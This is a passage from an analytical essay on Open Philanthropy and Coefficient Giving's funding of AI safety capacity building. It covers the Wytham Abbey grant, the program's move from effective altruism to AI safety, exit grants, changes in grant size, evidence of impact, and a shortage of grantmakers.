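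The grant for Wytham Abbey, a $23.2 million conference venue near Oxford, is the clearest example of the higher bar. Berger says it would no longer qualify. Open Philanthropy made the grant in 2021, when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. The venue's backers proposed it as a hub for workshops and retreats that would save the cost of hiring private venues. Open Philanthropy later asked the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell the building, which their agreement allowed if the venue proved poor value. Effective Ventures was to keep the proceeds for its running costs and other projects, so part of the money granted for a building in 2021 was to become general support without appearing in any later year's total.

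Berger regrets not objecting to the grant, because an "effective altruist castle" damaged the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it. He does not regret that the grant fell below the new bar. He argues that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding halves, the funder was too cautious before.

If other grants from 2021 and 2022 would also fail today's bar, spending on grants that would pass it has grown faster than the yearly totals. Berger names only this one, so it is hard to say how much faster.

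### From effective altruism to AI safety

In 2022 the program gave $26 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $12.7 million to EA Funds. Berger's highlights in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* include career advice, BlueDot Impact's courses, translations of effective altruism writing, and *Asterisk*, a journal on related topics.

The grants from spring 2025 look quite different. Good Ventures lists ten awards from March to June under "Global Catastrophic Risks", worth $37.1 million. Seven are clearly for AI safety, including bootcamps, a summer fellowship and a conference, and account for about 97% of the money. None has effective altruism in its title.

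Ten grants are a small sample, and the Centre for Effective Altruism remains a grantee. In 2026 Asya Bergal named it second, after MATS, in a list of the program's biggest grantees. But her suggestions for new projects are all about AI: videos and writing on AI risk, student retreats, introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists, programming for mid-career professionals, and events that bring together people who disagree about AI. She also suggests large events on AI risk, similar to EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference.

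The open calls changed in the same way. In 2022 they covered scholarships, student organisers, university courses and translations, while a later call was specifically for projects that build capacity to deal with transformative AI. Open Philanthropy describes the program's general aim as supporting people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees", which is broad enough to cover both periods.

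There are at least two reasons for the change. Berger wrote in 2024 that he wanted Open Philanthropy to have somewhat more independence from the effective altruism community, whose brand it could not control. Bergal thinks many more newcomers to AI safety found it through effective altruism before 2023, whereas now they often come to it directly. If she is right, the program would have had good reason to change its grants even if FTX had never damaged the movement's reputation.

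### Exit grants

The program also stopped funding some organisations, giving them exit grants, which are final grants that allow time to find other funders. Open Philanthropy recommended an exit grant of $582,000, to cover about a year, to FABRIC, a Czech organisation that runs camps where talented young people discuss rationality. An earlier grant to FABRIC provided $1,436,000 over two years, or $718,000 a year.

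Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* records a grant of $916,374 over two years from April 2025 for an online fellowship for young people interested in research careers. Non-Trivial's previous grant was about $1.26 million.

One possible explanation is Good Ventures' decision, announced in 2024, to stop funding a handful of "sub-causes". These made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Working in so many areas had taken too much of its leaders' time and energy. Good Ventures made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and planned to keep increasing its giving in most existing areas.

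For a program spending about $100 million a year, a tenth would be $10 million, so both exits would fit within the limit. FABRIC's exit is the more likely of the two to have resulted from the decision, because its exit grant came after February 2024 and Lightcone Infrastructure, which also has roots in the rationality community, lost its funding in the same period. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says that Good Ventures cut it off, according to a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum.

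Non-Trivial fits this explanation less well, because Good Ventures said in 2024 that it had already told the grantees immediately affected, yet Non-Trivial's last grant came in April 2025. Open Philanthropy gave no reason in either grant description.

A simpler explanation may be that both organisations work with young people. A reply under Bergal's post concedes that the case for working with high-school students is somewhat weaker if very powerful AI is coming soon, because they need longer to start useful work. Saving money was probably not the main motive, since the two exit grants total $1.5 million and BlueDot Impact alone received about 17 times as much in June 2025.

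### Larger grants

The table compares some of the program's largest known grants with one of its exit grants. The shares are upper limits, because the stated totals for 2022 and 2025 are minimums.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Share of that year's stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | March 2022 | $26 million | up to 26% |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2025 | $25.6 million | up to 17% |
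| FAR.AI, for events and outreach | April 2025 | $6.65 million over two years | up to 4% |
| Non-Trivial, exit grant | April 2025 | $0.9 million over two years | under 1% |
| Kairos | 2026 | $50 million over two years | no total yet |

BlueDot Impact and FAR.AI together received up to 22% of the program's 2025 total. Including MATS would probably raise that share considerably, since Bergal lists it first among the biggest grantees.

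The largest grant in the table for 2025 was no bigger than the largest for 2022, and it was a smaller share of the total. The program was already making very large grants before the collapse of FTX. Repeat grants to the same organisation are better evidence of growth. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records $1.8 million over two years from April 2024. The next grant, a year later, was 3.7 times as large, also over two years.

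The average size of new grants also seemed to double between May 2024 and July 2025, but BlueDot Impact's grant could account for the whole apparent change. Without it, the average falls from about $650,000 to about $540,000. If the program's running total grew by the least that rounding allows, the average would be about $325,000, no higher than for older grants.

The $50 million for Kairos is a clearer break, at about half of what the program said it gave to everyone in 2022. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and twelve when it announced the money. It received 6,000 applications for the latest round of its research mentorship program, up from 2,400 six months earlier. The demand is real, but Kairos is harder to judge by its record because its staff quadrupled within a year.

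Grant sizes may have changed partly because intermediaries now distribute some of the money. Open Philanthropy used to fund student groups directly, but later decided to move that work elsewhere because it took so much staff time. Kairos now funds AI safety groups at universities. One large grant to an intermediary can replace many small direct grants while funding the same students.

### Does the work do good?

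Bergal's case for doing more relies heavily on the 2023 survey, in which 60% of respondents named something the team funded. She acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, which are likely to know the people they have helped. Respondents also knew which funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway.

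The results also support the program's older grants better than its newer ones. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, and five named BlueDot Impact's online AI Safety Fundamentals course. University groups and 80,000 Hours were each named far more often. Seven respondents named ESPR, a rationality camp of the kind that FABRIC runs. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and BlueDot Impact were new, so the low numbers are only weak evidence against them, though they also don't support giving BlueDot Impact $25.6 million.

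Bergal also published nine people's accounts of how they entered the field, which she says are partly cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn told her that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Others describe a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had sped up her entry into the field by perhaps six months, though this also led to a fellowship.

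That difference matters for Bergal's argument about recruiting a friend, in which the recruiter gets credit for the friend's whole career. If the friend would have joined six months later anyway, the recruiter has added only those six months, or about 1% of a 40-year career. If the work could make a difference for only five more years, six months would be 10% of the time left, so people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to value a small head start.

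Some people think the work has done serious harm. One reader of Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of earlier capacity building on existential risk. The reader thought that counting them would probably make the overall effect strongly negative, because the companies sped up the technology that people in the field worry about.

Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement against catastrophic risks. She doubts that the companies sped up powerful AI enough to deprive the world of much useful preparation time. She thinks that without the movement, people would be facing the same risks more blindly. She also expects future harm of this kind to be much smaller, since AI now attracts enormous amounts of money and attention from people with no interest in catastrophic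 risks.

Her point about counting both sides is fair, but it does not show which side is larger. That depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived without these companies, and on what people would have done with the extra time. Neither Bergal nor the reader offers an estimate. Habryka agrees that one must count the benefits as broadly as the costs, but still finds it plausible that the net effect has been strongly negative. He would judge projects separately, and worries most about those that steer people into jobs where the incentives favour building more powerful AI.

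It is easier to check what people do after current training programs. One commenter cites a MATS survey in which 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). A later reply, apparently from someone at MATS, gives a less favorable ratio of eight safety jobs to each capabilities job.

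Even a ratio of eight to one could be very good, because the safety field is much smaller and one extra researcher may matter more there. The same reply includes a guess that a program would break even with one new safety researcher for every hundred new capabilities researchers. This reasoning works if the balance between the two fields is what matters. Someone who thinks the main danger is how soon powerful AI arrives will still see every person sent into capabilities as harmful.

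### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says it now lacks grantmakers more than money. The imbalance began before the 2022 shocks. According to Berger, its catastrophic-risk giving grew more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022, while the number of program staff only doubled. He also estimated that opportunities above the funding bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly of late. At that rate, $100 million of opportunities in 2022 would have become about $340 million by 2025, more than twice the program's stated total. The comparison is rough because the growth estimate also covers AI and biosecurity.

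According to the program's own figures, it gave about $15 million per team member in 2021 and nearly the same in 2025. This is consistent with a shortage of staff limiting its grantmaking, but doesn't prove it, because a funder that plans to give more will also hire more people.

There are few people to hire. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. By Bergal's figures, Coefficient Giving's AI teams have about 33 staff, which may well be more than half of the total. When the teams were recruiting in spring 2026, they expected a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in grants in the first year.

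Coefficient Giving has money to spare, but says it cannot simply give more to MATS and other groups it already knows, for three reasons. Some want to rely on it less, some would spend the extra money on work below its funding bar, and others are waiting for someone to investigate them. Only the last reason comes from a shortage of staff. Larger grants are one way to work around that shortage, since a single investigation of Kairos can lead to $50 million in funding.

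Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

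Nobody knows how much of this will go to catastrophic risks, let alone to capacity building. Half a percent of $40 billion would be $200 million a year, more than the $150 million the program reports for 2025. At the program's current rate of about $14 million per person, granting that much would take about 14 more staff.
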